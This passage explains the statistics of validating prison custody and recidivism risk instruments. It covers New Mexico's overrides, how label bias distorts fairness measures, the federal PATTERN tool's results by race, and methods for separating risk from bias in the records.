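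Overridden people have disciplinary records, but from a custody level other than the one they were scored for. Severson and colleagues used these records to compare average counts of general misconduct by scored and actual level.

| Scored level | Placed at I | Placed at II | Placed at III | Placed at IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| II | 1.17 | 2.41 | 1.10 | 0.39 |
| III | none | 1.48 | 2.87 | 0.72 |
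| IV | none | none | 2.10 | 2.20 |

People with a Level I score who went to Level II had fewer findings than people with the same score who stayed at Level I. They may have been lower-risk to begin with, or Level II may have suppressed their misconduct, and comparing people across the row can't show which. Comparing people within a column is more useful because they all lived at the same level. At Level II, people who scored at Level I averaged 0.56 findings and those who scored at Level II averaged 2.41. At Level IV, the averages rise steadily with the score, from 0.15 to 2.20. So the score seems to carry information about risk that the override didn't reflect, and Severson and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that the department was supervising many people too closely.

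The order of these averages is more reliable than their size. The average here for people who scored and stayed at Level II is 2.41, but the study's main table of infractions implies about 1.3 for the same group, and the report doesn't explain the difference. People moved up because of illness or a long sentence may also behave well for reasons unrelated to their score.

### What dropping or keeping people does to a group comparison

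Suppose 100 people in each of two groups score at Level I, and 20 in each group would commit misconduct if everyone stayed there. Staff move 10 people from group A to a higher level and choose well, since 6 of them would have committed misconduct at Level I. They also move up 60 people from group B on weak suspicion, and 12 of them would have committed misconduct, which is no better than choosing at random.

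| What the researcher does | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the people moved up | 14 of 90 (16%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Keeps them, and the higher level halves misconduct | 17 of 100 (17%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |
| Keeps them, and the higher level raises misconduct by half | 23 of 100 (23%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

The groups pose the same risk, but a researcher who drops the overridden people will find that a Level I score is too lenient to group B. This happens because staff chose whom to override in group B almost blindly, so the people left behind are as risky as before, while group A's remaining members look safer. A researcher who keeps the overridden people will find the score too harsh on group B if higher custody suppresses misconduct, and too lenient if it provokes misconduct. Statistical corrections exist, but they require assumptions about how the missing people would have behaved.

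This problem already affects New Mexico's figures. Older people, women and non-Hispanic white people were more likely than others to have an override to a higher level, and Native American people were too at reclassification. Among the people who remained, Hispanic people had more general misconduct than white, Black or Native American people, with no significant difference in serious violence. Overrides had removed different shares of these groups, so these results can't show how the groups would have compared at their scored levels. Severson and colleagues recommended testing the forms' accuracy by race and ethnicity but did not do so. A study of Pennsylvania would have the same problem, because Black people's overrides there were more often upward.

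### Which overrides can carry bias

A policy that bars anyone serving a sentence for murder from Level I applies regardless of an official's impression of the person. The reason for the override is also on file, so a researcher can at least describe who is missing from a validation study. But a uniform rule can still affect some groups more than others. Under the rules in force until 2025 (New Mexico Corrections Department, 2023), an immigration detainer ruled out Level I, which can only affect people who are not citizens. A felony detainer ruled out Levels I and II. Felony detainers accounted for 41 per cent of overrides among people who scored at Level II, and they could be based on charges that no court had yet decided.

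Health restrictions accounted for 28 per cent of overrides among people who scored at Level I. One staff member told the researchers about a man who could not go to a lower level because he was on insulin. The rule applied regardless of how officers felt about him. Such rules may also explain why older people were moved up more often.

Discretionary overrides depend more on who makes them. Staff can raise someone's level for a history of behaviour problems that the form has "not fully addressed", which lets them count the same conduct again. These overrides are also easier to keep than to remove, because a supervisor can renew one alone but only a committee can remove it. The director of adult prisons must approve a discretionary decision to lower someone's level if it involves a transfer, but not a decision to raise it.

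Suspected gang ties can lead to either a mandatory or a discretionary override. For men, policy requires Level IV if the department's intelligence unit has confirmed or suspects active membership of a "security threat group". This override is mandatory, but it can rest on a judgement that someone is a member. A separate discretionary override covers suspected members of street gangs, and the forms also add points for suspected membership. Staff in the focus groups complained that the label stayed on the form after people had gone through a programme for leaving gangs. The mandatory gang rule can explain only a small part of the missing records, however, because only 6 per cent of all overrides placed people in Level IV.

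The study's split between mandatory and discretionary overrides is doubtful. About 16 per cent of the overrides it counted moved people down, which a mandatory override cannot do, yet it classed only 7 per cent as discretionary. On its current form, the department instructs staff to tick every mandatory factor that applies, whether or not it changes the level. If staff did the same earlier, the study may have counted some discretionary reductions as mandatory.

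### What a high override rate says

Hardyman and Austin apply their norm of 5 to 15 per cent only to discretionary overrides and give no limit for mandatory ones. The Legislative Finance Committee interpreted the guidance as allowing 5 to 15 per cent of each. The difference matters in New Mexico, where discretionary overrides affected about 3 per cent of records if they made up 7 per cent of all overrides, and at least 7 per cent of records if every downward move was discretionary. On either estimate, the state did not have too many discretionary overrides under Hardyman and Austin's norm, but the score determined custody in only about half of cases.

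Official counts can also miss departures from the score. An earlier university study, reported by the Legislative Finance Committee, found mandatory overrides in about a quarter of classifications. In another quarter, people went to a higher level than they had scored with no override or other documented reason. The committee's *Performance Report Card* puts the total for 2014 to 2016 at nearly 60 per cent. Staff in the focus groups described one likely route. When the form did not raise the level of someone who kept breaking the rules, they often asked the central classification bureau to house that person at a higher level. The committee estimated that all departures from the score cost the state up to $28 million a year.

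A high rate of discretionary overrides usually means that staff think the form leaves out something important. They may be right, or they may be adding their own prejudices, and the only way to find out is to look at later conduct under comparable conditions. A high rate of mandatory overrides means that officials have decided in advance to set aside the score for whole classes of people. Neither kind of override proves that the form predicts badly, and New Mexico's table suggests that the score was often a better guide to conduct than the placement. A low rate is not proof of quality either, since staff may simply defer to the score. Canada's Custody Rating Scale, which matches staff decisions in about 74 per cent of cases, would also look heavily overridden by the American norm.

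The override rate at each scored level matters more to a validation study than the overall rate. An overall rate of 20 per cent would do modest harm if overrides were spread evenly across levels, but could leave almost nobody at the bottom of the scale to test if they were concentrated among people with low scores.

### Rescoring from the people who remained

Severson and colleagues proposed new points based on how well each answer predicted serious violence. The old reclassification form gave 11 points for recent offences in all three disciplinary classes and 2 points for being 21 or under. But the predicted chance of serious violence was 3.5 per cent for men with recent offences in all three classes, 2.7 per cent for men with no such offences, and 5.5 per cent for men aged 21 or under. The proposal included 8 points for youth, fewer points for the severity of the current conviction, and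 shorter periods for counting old violence, escapes and gang activity. It also dropped the items on drug trafficking, clean conduct and work performance, and ended mandatory overrides for health and felony detainers.

In Severson's one-day count, placing men by score alone would move more of them than changing the points would. If scores alone decided placement, switching from the old points to the new ones would change the level of 30 per cent of men at reclassification. Moving the same men from where they actually lived to the level on the new form would relocate 72 per cent, mostly down to Level I.

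The department adopted most of the proposals in May 2025, in a revision of the New Mexico Corrections Department's *Institutional Scoring and Risk Assessment* (2001). It chose to count violence over five years instead of three, and it ended both mandatory overrides. Pending charges that could add prison time are now grounds for a discretionary override, so a committee now decides some of what a fixed rule used to decide. The rule on suspected gang members stayed. A 21-year-old man with no other points now scores 8, the top of Level I. A suspected gang link adds 3 points and puts him at Level II, and if the intelligence unit believes he is an active member of a security threat group, he goes to Level IV.

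The new points are based on people whom the old overrides had left at their scored level. The department now applies them to people whom those overrides had moved, including those with health restrictions and detainers who scored at Level I. Nobody knows yet how well the points predict their conduct there. Hardyman and Austin recommend revalidating an instrument every three to five years, and New Mexico's next study should observe many of these people at their scored level for the first time. It will still have almost no outcomes at Levels I to III for men whom the intelligence unit suspects of active gang membership.

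## What fairness measures show when the outcome record is biased

New Mexico's study lost half its records because of overrides, but even a complete sample can mislead. Most fairness measures compare a score with an outcome that officials decided or recorded. If that record contains more error for one group than for another, it has label bias. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes some measurement error as inevitable and treats error that skews the outcome against a vulnerable group as the most serious kind. A fairness measure that relies on a biased outcome can make an unfair instrument look fair or a fair one look unfair.

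### Four measures

In the formulas below, S is a person's score. H is 1 if the score puts the person at the higher custody level and 0 if it doesn't. Y is 1 if the record contains the outcome, such as an upheld misconduct charge, and 0 otherwise. A is the person's group, a or b. P(H = 1 | A = a) is the chance that the score puts a member of group a at the higher custody level.

Demographic parity requires the same placement rate in both groups:

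P(H = 1 | A = a) = P(H = 1 | A = b)

Error-rate balance requires the same false-positive rate (FPR), the share of people without the outcome whom the score sent up, and the same false-negative rate (FNR), the share of people with the outcome whom it left down:

P(H = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(H = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

P(H = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(H = 0 | Y = 1, A = b)

Calibration by group requires a score to mean the same observed rate in each group, at every value s:

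P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b)

Researchers usually test calibration with a regression of the outcome on score plus race, as in Minnesota:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁S + β₂A

Here p is the chance that Y is 1, and A is 1 for group b and 0 for group a. If β₂ is close to zero, race adds little to the prediction once the score is included. A positive β₂ means that group b has the outcome more often than group a at the same score, so the score underpredicts for group b. This version assumes that the gap is similar at every score, and adding an S × A term tests that assumption.

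Demographic parity is the only one of these measures that doesn't use the recorded outcome, Y, so label bias cannot affect it. But it also ignores risk, which is why equal proportions at each custody level in Wisconsin did little to settle whether the instrument was fair.

### Chouldechova's identity

The other measures can conflict. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores US defendants' chance of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its use in Broward County, Florida. It had rated as high-risk 45 per cent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, against 23 per cent of the white ones. Defenders of the tool replied that a given score went with about the same reoffending rate in both groups. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right, because

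FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In this formula, p is the base rate, the share of the group with the outcome, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of people rated high who have it. In a group of 1,000, the score correctly rates 1,000 × p × (1 − FNR) people as high, where FNR is the false-negative rate. For each of them, it also rates (1 − PPV)/PPV people without the outcome as high. Dividing the total number wrongly rated high by the 1,000 × (1 − p) people without the outcome gives the false-positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, an imperfect score cannot give them both equal false-positive rates and equal false-negative rates. In Broward County, the recorded base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants.

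The conflict appears in newer models too. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, trained four kinds of model on data from the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department. Among people who did not reoffend, all four wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black people than for white people, by 4 to 9 percentage points. But their predictions that someone would not reoffend were right slightly more often for white people, which Joshi counts as bias against white people. The paper contributes significance tests that can rule out chance as the cause of such gaps, but the tests take the recorded outcome as given.

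*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a popular reading of the identity, in which unequal error rates are a by-product of different base rates and perhaps inconsequential. That reading depends on the recorded base rates being accurate. Suppose 20 per cent of prisoners commit serious misconduct in each of two groups of 1,000. Staff record it with probability 0.5 in group a and 0.8 in group b, so the records show base rates of 10 and 16 per cent. If a score has the same PPV (30 per cent) and the same false-negative rate (40 per cent) in both groups, measured on the records, the identity requires false-positive rates of 16 per cent for group a and 27 per cent for group b.

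An analyst might attribute that gap to worse conduct in group b, although the two groups behave identically. The gap is wider when measured against actual conduct. The score sends 200 people from group a and 320 from group b to higher custody. If recording doesn't depend on the score, 120 of these people in each group actually committed misconduct. That leaves 80 false positives among the 800 people in group a who followed the rules (10 per cent) and 200 among the 800 in group b (25 per cent).

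### When the target is a past assignment

If Y is the custody level that staff once chose, a "false positive" is a person whom the instrument assigns to higher custody but staff kept in lower custody. Every error rate then measures disagreement with staff. In a hypothetical prison with two groups of 100 people, a and b, staff move 30 people from each group to higher custody for good reason and another 20 from group b without good reason. Measured against Y, an instrument that copies all these decisions, including the 20 unjustified ones, has zero error rates and perfect calibration in both groups.

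A corrected instrument that places only the 30 in each group at the higher level looks worse on all of these measures, and so appears biased even though the bias has been removed. Its accuracy falls to 90 per cent, and its false-negative rate is zero for group a and 40 per cent for group b. Among the people it leaves at the lower level, staff had moved up 20 of 70 in group b and none in group a, so the regression shows underprediction for group b.

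The corrected version would score better on demographic parity here, but only because the example gives both groups the same risk. The match between Pennsylvania's records and Dhar and colleagues' copy is the same kind of evidence as the perfect scores above.

### When the target is recorded misconduct

The two groups of 1,000 illustrate what happens when a designer fits the score to conduct instead. The records list 100 people with misconduct in group a and 160 in group b. Suppose earlier reports carry this whole difference into the score, so that everyone in group a scores 10 per cent and everyone in group b scores 16 per cent.

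That score is perfectly calibrated against the records, because 10 per cent of people who score 10 and 16 per cent of people who score 16 have recorded misconduct. The race term is also zero, since the score alone reproduces both rates. A threshold of 12 per cent for higher custody would place all 1,000 people in group b there and nobody from group a. The 800 people in group b who kept the rules would then live under stricter conditions than the 200 in group a who broke them.

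Demographic parity and error-rate balance both fail badly here, with rates of 0 and 100 per cent. They would fail in exactly the same way if the real rates were 10 and 16 per cent and staff recorded everything. The two situations produce identical records, so no calculation on those records can tell them apart.

It is also unclear which group the prison has misplaced, and so what the remedy for the unequal treatment should be. If officials mean that nobody with a real risk above 12 per cent should live at the lower level, group b is in the right place and group a is under-classified. If they chose 12 per cent to fill 1,000 beds, group b is over-classified, since an even-handed score would have filled them from both groups.

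A correct score would fail the test. Suppose the designer knew the real rates and gave everyone a score of 20 per cent. Group b's odds of recorded misconduct would still be 1.7 times as high, and in groups of this size the race term would be highly significant. An analyst would report that the score underpredicts for group b. The obvious repair, raising group b's scores, would build the officers' habits into the instrument.

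Under-recording can also hide real risk. Suppose 32 per cent of group a and 20 per cent of group b commit misconduct, with the same recording probabilities as before. Records now show 16 per cent in both groups, and the score gives everyone 16 per cent. It passes all four measures wherever the cut-off falls, even though group a is much more likely to commit misconduct. The mistake mostly harms people who share a wing with group a. This could happen in a crowded dormitory where officers see little, or wherever staff leave fights out of the tracking system, as the Ombudsman found in Ontario.

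### When placement changes conduct

Even when misconduct is recorded perfectly, the error rates are wrong if the custody level affects behaviour. In the next example, a score sends 400 of 1,000 people to the higher level. If everyone were held at the lower level, 40 per cent of those 400 would commit misconduct, compared with 20 per cent of the other 600. The table gives the measures a researcher would calculate from people's conduct after placement.

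| What the higher level does to misconduct | PPV | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 33% | 43% |
| Halves it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Raises it by half | 60% | 25% | 33% |

The score and the people are the same in every row. In the second row, 80 of the 160 people the score correctly flagged appear to be false positives.

Prisons' effects on misconduct can also distort comparisons between groups. If most of group a's higher-custody places are in prisons that suppress misconduct, and most of group b's are in prisons that provoke it, the false-positive rates will be 40 per cent for group a and 25 per cent for group b. The instrument will appear to treat group a more harshly, although it scored both groups identically. Differences of this size are plausible, since Caceres Bravo found that some Pennsylvania prisons double a man's rate of minor misconduct.

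### PATTERN, the federal reoffending tool

The federal prison system has the most detailed published results by race for any tool of this kind. Its tool, PATTERN (the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), predicts reoffending after release. It doesn't set custody levels, but it draws many of its items from the Federal Bureau of Prisons' custody assessment, including criminal history, past violence and incident reports. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the tool. People who stay at minimum or low risk earn 15 days of credit towards earlier release from prison for every 30 days, while others earn 10. People rated medium or high must also petition the warden before their credits count, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. A score that is too high can therefore lengthen a person's time in prison.

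The latest review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), covers 40,293 people who left federal prisons in the year to September 2019. The tool, PATTERN, has separate versions for men and women, and for general and violent recidivism. General recidivism means any rearrest, apart from most traffic offences, or return to federal custody within three years. Violent recidivism means rearrest for a violent offence. The overall AUCs were between .745 and .776.

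The table gives the results for men. The last two columns give results from the regression of outcome on score plus race, in percentage points. A negative figure means men in the group reoffended less often than white men with the same score, so the tool overpredicted for them relative to white men.

| Group | General recidivism | Rated medium or high | FPR | FNR | General gap from white men | Violent gap from white men |
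|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | 38% | 19% | 37% | n/a | n/a |
| Black | 50% | 59% | 41% | 23% | −6.6 | +4.9 |
| Hispanic | 42% | 39% | 23% | 39% | −4.3 | +1.3 |
| Native American | 72% | 65% | 41% | 25% | +12.5 | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Asian | 28% | 26% | 12% | 37% | −9.3 | −2.1 (not significant) |

Women's general results follow the same pattern, with gaps of −7.9 points for Black women, −4.4 for Hispanic women and +11.1 for Native American women.

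Among men with no recorded reoffending, Black men were about twice as likely as white men to have had a medium or high rating. Chouldechova's identity helps to explain this gap in false-positive rates. If Black men had white men's base rate but kept their own PPV (66 per cent) and false-negative rate, their false-positive rate would fall from about 40 to about 30 per cent. The difference in recorded reoffending therefore accounts for a little under half of the gap. Much of the rest comes from Black men's lower PPV, which is another sign of overprediction.

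The most likely bias in arrest records would not reverse the finding that PATTERN overpredicts general reoffending by Black men. If police arrest Black men more readily than white men for the same conduct, the records overstate Black men's reoffending, and the real overprediction is larger than the measured 6.6 points. The finding that PATTERN underpredicts violence by Black men is less secure, because the same bias could produce it even if the tool's predictions were not too low. Fogliato and colleagues cite limited evidence that unequal policing is not a major factor in violent arrests, but PATTERN's violent category includes weapons offences, which police often discover by searching people. Black men's three-year violent rearrest rate was 24.8 per cent, so closer policing would have to account for roughly a fifth of that rate to remove the 4.9-point gap, which is possible but would be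 a large effect.

Of the Native American men whom PATTERN rated minimum or low risk, 53 per cent were arrested or returned to custody within three years. The records cannot show whether PATTERN underestimates Native American men's reoffending or the authorities watch them more closely after release.

### What revisions have changed

The Justice Department has revised PATTERN several times. After public comment on the first version, it removed two items that critics thought would widen racial disparities, according to the National Institute of Justice. A review published in January 2021 found errors in how items were scored and coded. The department rebuilt the tool with corrected data and adopted it as version 1.3 in 2022. The rebuild neither solved nor worsened the existing overprediction.

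The attorney general also moved the cut-offs for the general tool in April 2022, which reduced its racial impact. Moving a cut-off changes how many people in each group qualify for the extra credits, so it affects demographic parity and error rates. It cannot change the recidivism rate associated with a given score, and the relative overprediction for Black men and women has since grown. It rose from 6.9 points for Black women released in 2018 to 7.9 for those released in 2019.

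In September 2023 the Bureau announced work with the University of California, Berkeley, on using reconviction instead of rearrest as the outcome. This would exclude arrests that did not lead to a conviction, which helps if police arrest one group on weaker evidence. It would still miss offences that never led to an arrest, and prosecutors' decisions and the pressure of plea bargains would also affect the outcome record.

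GAO found that version 1.3 of PATTERN was still the most recent in January 2026, and noted that the Justice Department's duty to report to Congress each year on the First Step Act had expired in 2025. The latest review of the tool that the Federal Bureau of Prisons listed was from August 2024. The next review was to cover people released in the year ending September 2020, the first group to include people whom staff had scored with PATTERN before release.

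### How much hidden reoffending overturns a result

Fogliato and colleagues worked out how sensitive a fairness finding is to label bias. They call people who reoffend without being arrested hidden recidivists. For simplicity, they assume that there are no wrongful arrests and that the record for Black defendants is complete, so α stands for the extra hidden recidivists among white defendants, as a share of all white defendants. They don't assume anything about who these people are or whether their scores are high or low, and instead find the best and worst cases.

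For the false-positive rate the limits are

(p₀₁ − α) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α) ≤ true FPR ≤ p₀₁ / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

where p₀₁ is the share of the group rated high with no recorded outcome and p₀₀ the share rated low with none. The lower limit applies if all the hidden recidivists had high ratings, and the upper limit if they all had low ones.

COMPAS passed the usual calibration test on the Broward County records. The method shows that it could fail if the share of white defendants who were hidden recidivists (α) were 4 per cent, and that it might well fail at 7 per cent whatever their scores. In a version of the test that compares the groups score by score, 20 hidden recidivists were enough to make it fail if they all scored 8 out of 10. The AUC for white defendants was .69 on the records, but it could be anywhere from .63 to .76 if α were 5 per cent. When Fogliato and colleagues set α at 12 per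 cent, so that Black and white defendants reoffended equally often, most of the possible disparities were larger than the recorded ones.

A finding of bias can also be wrong if the outcome record misses some reoffending. A tool built with data from Pennsylvania's sentencing commission overestimated white people's risk of rearrest. It would have been calibrated if 1,001 white people had reoffended undetected, making up 6.9 per cent of all the white people who reoffended. In that case, correcting the tool to match arrests would have raised Black people's scores relative to white people's for no good reason.

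PATTERN's false-positive gap is more robust under the same formula. If Black and white men really reoffend equally often, then 6.8 per cent of white men reoffended without being arrested, and white men's true false-positive rate lies between 8 and 22 per cent, against 41 per cent for Black men. The calibration gap on the general tool would also widen, because unrecorded reoffending by white men means that Black men are safer, relative to white men with the same scores, than the records suggest. These limits assume that the arrest record for Black men is correct, so they do not account for wrongful arrests.

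### When the records are missing

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, considered people who never enter the data. They trained a model on New York police stops to predict who was carrying a weapon. They adjusted it so that, among the people police had stopped, it wrongly targeted 11 per cent of those without weapons in every racial group. To estimate how it would treat the whole city, they gave more weight to stops from precincts and racial groups that police had stopped less often. The estimated rate was still 11 per cent for white people but rose to 14 per cent for Black people, 15 per cent for Black Hispanic people and 20 per cent for white Hispanic people.

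The reason is how people came to be in the data. If police stop white people only when they look very suspicious, the innocent white people in the data look riskier than innocent white people in general. A threshold that wrongly flags 11 per cent of those in the data will therefore flag a smaller share of innocent white people overall. A group that police stop on slight suspicion does not get this advantage. Kallus and Zhou call this a disparate benefit of the doubt and prove that, under certain conditions, an adjusted model disadvantages the same group that the original decisions did. They call the disparity that remains after adjustment residual unfairness.

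The figures for the city depend on the assumption that stopped people resemble their neighbours of the same race in other respects, which is doubtful because police use judgement in deciding whom to stop. The general point still applies to prisons. Even if New Mexico had equalised error rates among people who stayed at their scored level, the rates might still have been unequal among everyone the form scores.

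### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

Researchers usually cannot see true outcomes, so some recent studies create data in which those outcomes are known. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports simulations in which the recorded outcome was wrong by a known amount. None of the fairness constraints that used the record removed the real disparities. Enforcing demographic parity removed them completely when the bias in the record was a simple uniform shift, but not when the bias was more complicated.

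*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested models that outline objects in pictures, using clean labels that the researchers deliberately corrupted. As they raised the corruption from 50 to 75 per cent in a set of face photographs, the accuracy gap between groups on the corrupted labels fell from 11.4 to 10.0 per cent, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0 per cent. Someone checking only the corrupted labels would have thought the model was getting fairer. The paper calls this the biased ruler effect and warns that closing the observed gap could increase the real one. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the subject, so the same thing can happen when prison instruments are tested against biased outcome records.

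*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that knowing a person lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood improves a forecast of rearrest, because police make more arrests there, but wrongly suggests that the person is more likely to offend. Using this information can therefore make a forecast more accurate about recorded arrests but less accurate about actual conduct. The paper also notes that violent rearrest is a more meaningful outcome to predict, but is too rare to give designers much data.

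The last table shows what conclusions some of the main findings support, given the target each one uses. The methods that could reduce the uncertainty need evidence from outside the outcome record.

| Finding | Target | What it licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania copies match each group's historical rate of high custody | Past custody levels | The copies repeat past placements. It gives no information on whether those were warranted. |
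| Race adds nothing to Minnesota's score for men | Upheld discipline convictions | The score predicts the record evenly. It predicts conduct evenly only if staff record evenly. |
| One group has a higher false-positive rate at equal PPV and FNR | Any recorded outcome | The recorded base rates differ. Conduct, recording or placement could be the cause. |
| PATTERN overpredicts general recidivism for Black men by 6.6 points relative to white men | Rearrest or return to custody | Real overprediction, probably larger, if police arrest Black men at least as readily as white men for the same conduct. |
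| PATTERN underpredicts violent recidivism for Black men by 4.9 points relative to white men | Violent rearrest | Probable underprediction, unless closer policing explains about a fifth of Black men's violent rearrests. |
| People above a cut-off have less misconduct than people below it | Conduct after placement | Either the higher level suppresses misconduct or the score ranks people wrongly. An estimate of the placement effect is needed to tell which. |

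## Methods for separating risk from inherited bias

Prison agencies can collect some of the evidence missing from the outcome record, and researchers can sometimes calculate how much the gap matters. The table lists seven methods, the problem each addresses, and the decisions researchers have tried it on.

| Method | Problem it addresses | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict an outcome that officers influence less | Uneven recording | Custody, for serious misconduct only |
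| Weigh what each item predicts against the disparity it adds | Biased items | Bail and arrest data |
| Predict conduct under one fixed level | Placement effects | Child welfare |
| Compare lenient and strict decision-makers | Missing outcomes | Bail; on custody, only comparisons at cut-offs |
| Calculate how uneven recording would have to be | Uneven recording | Pretrial and sentencing tools |
| Train on white people's records | Biased items and records | Bail |
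| Revalidate regularly and randomise some placements | Placement effects, loss of accuracy | Custody, in California's trial of two forms |

### An outcome that officers influence less

If officers differ in how readily they write up insolence, designers can fit the instrument to predict outcomes that depend less on the officer. Examples are escapes, which are found by headcount, and wounds that need stitches, which leave a medical record whoever was on duty.

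Berk, Kriegler and Baek (2005) took a step in this direction in *Forecasting Dangerous Inmate Misconduct*, using the 9,662 men scored on California's revised form in the state's randomised trial. They tried to predict only offences that would usually be major felonies outside prison, such as assault, robbery and drug trafficking. Fewer than 3 per cent of the men had one on record within two years. A logistic regression put no man's chance of such an offence above 3 per cent. A random forest that weighted all errors equally predicted no serious misconduct for any of the 1,000 men held back for testing, and was right about 961.

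Prison officials told the researchers that missing a dangerous man was about ten times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one. With that weighting, the forest flagged 228 of the 1,000 men. Twenty of those flagged had serious misconduct, so the forest wrongly flagged about ten men for each one it correctly identified. It missed another 19 who had serious misconduct. At a ratio of five to one, it flagged 139 men, 15 of whom had serious misconduct.

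Fairness is also harder to test when the outcome is rare. Suppose one group commits an offence one and a half times as often as another. If the rates are 20 and 30 per cent, a study needs about 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 1 and 1.5 per cent, it needs about 7,700 in each group. Few states could test an injury-based score separately for women, or for a small ethnic group, without pooling many years of records.

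The California outcome still began with an officer's report. It included drug trafficking, which prisons often discover by searching people. Outside prison, the evidence of unequal enforcement is strongest for drug offences. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so.

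Using injuries as the outcome solves only half of this problem, because clinic records show who was hurt, but officers usually decide who attacked. Using escapes raises a different problem because people in maximum custody have few chances to escape, so an instrument fitted to escapes would partly reflect where people had been held.

### Weighing each item

An item such as earlier convictions can predict misconduct and also carry the bias of a court. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, measure that bias one item at a time. For a form that adds up points, the gap in average score between two groups whose members behave the same is

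Δ = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + …

β is the number of points an item gives per unit, and Γ is how much more of that item one group has than another, on average, among people with the same conduct. Suppose Black prisoners have 0.6 more earlier convictions than white prisoners who behave identically, because police and prosecutors treated them more severely. If the form gives 2 points per conviction, the item adds 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 points to the gap. A designer can compare that figure with the AUC the form would lose without the item, and drop an item that adds a lot to the gap but little to prediction. If an item adds a lot to both, the designer can subtract Γ from each Black person's value before fitting the weights, a step Arnold and colleagues call purging.

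The calculation depends on how people actually behaved, but prisons have only records of conduct. If officers write up Black prisoners more readily than white prisoners for the same behavior, a white prisoner has probably misbehaved more than a Black prisoner with the same record. Assuming they behaved equally makes Γ, and therefore the measured disparity, too small.

Designers usually keep any item that improves prediction. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, worked out when this makes a forecast worse. In an invented example, a prison has two wings. On each wing, half the men break a rule in 60 per cent of review periods and the other half in 20 per cent. Staff on the strict wing report 80 per cent of breaches, and staff on the lenient wing report 40 per cent. The table covers men who had no report in the last period.

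| In the next period | Strict wing | Lenient wing |
|---|---|---|
| Break a rule | 35% | 38% |
| Receive a report | 28% | 15% |

A clean record is slightly stronger evidence of good behaviour on the strict wing, because staff there miss less misconduct. A model that includes the wing will still rate men with clean records there as almost twice as risky as men with clean records elsewhere, because it predicts reported misconduct. Leaving the wing out of the model gives all these men the same score, which is much closer to the truth.

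The general rule is to leave out an item Z if, among people who are alike on the other items X, it goes with more of the recorded outcome Y′ but less of the true outcome Y, or the reverse:

sign Cov(Y, Z | X) = −sign Cov(Y′, Z | X)

An agency can calculate the right-hand side from its files, but it has to assume the left-hand side because nobody observes Y. In the example, the wing has no effect on behaviour. If the strict wing also provoked misconduct, its men might really be riskier, and leaving out the item would hide that. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had the same problem with 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. They had to simulate who reoffended, and whether to include the location of the arrest depended on how strongly they assumed neighbourhood affected crime.

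Prisons have dropped items before, but usually because the items predicted little. California removed marital status from its revised form for that reason. The National Institute of Corrections' *Examining Disparity in Prison Classification Systems* announces findings from a study of racial and ethnic disparity conducted with Massachusetts. Those findings may show more directly what individual items contribute.

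### Predicting conduct under one fixed level

To remove the effect of placement, designers can predict misconduct as if everyone lived at the same custody level. The target changes from P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of misconduct under whatever level staff chose, to P(Y(a) = 1 | X), the chance if the person were at level a. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) sets out how to estimate this. A prison would choose a baseline level such as medium, fit the model only to people who lived at that level, and use it to score everyone.

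Testing the model is harder, because people who lived at medium differ from the rest. Coston and colleagues estimate the average risk at the baseline as the mean, over everybody, of

ŝ(X) + [(1 − T) / (1 − π(X))] × (Y − ŝ(X))

where ŝ is the predicted risk at the baseline, T is 1 for people whom staff placed elsewhere, and π is the chance of being placed elsewhere. The calculation starts from the prediction for each person, then corrects it using the errors observed at the baseline. If only one in four men with a given record stayed at medium, each of those men's errors counts four times. The estimate is called doubly robust because it is sound if either the risk model or the placement model is right.

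Researchers tested the fixed-decision model on more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide whether to investigate a family. An ordinary model did better when both were judged against observed outcomes. The doubly robust test ranked the fixed-decision model higher, because investigations had lowered the risk of many families and the ordinary model had learned to classify those families as safe. At the rate at which staff were then opening investigations, the ordinary model would have screened out nearly half of the cases in which authorities later removed a child from home, while the fixed-decision model would have caught 73 per cent of them. Judging by observed outcomes also made the fixed-decision model look poorly calibrated by race, because staff investigated Black families more often.

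The method needs conditions that are harder to meet in a prison. Designers must have a record of everything that influenced both placement and conduct, but officers often act on things they never write down. Everyone must also have had some chance of being housed at the baseline level, a condition called overlap. If staff strictly apply the score on the invented form in the first section, nobody with 12 points stays at medium, so 1 − π is zero and the formula divides by zero.

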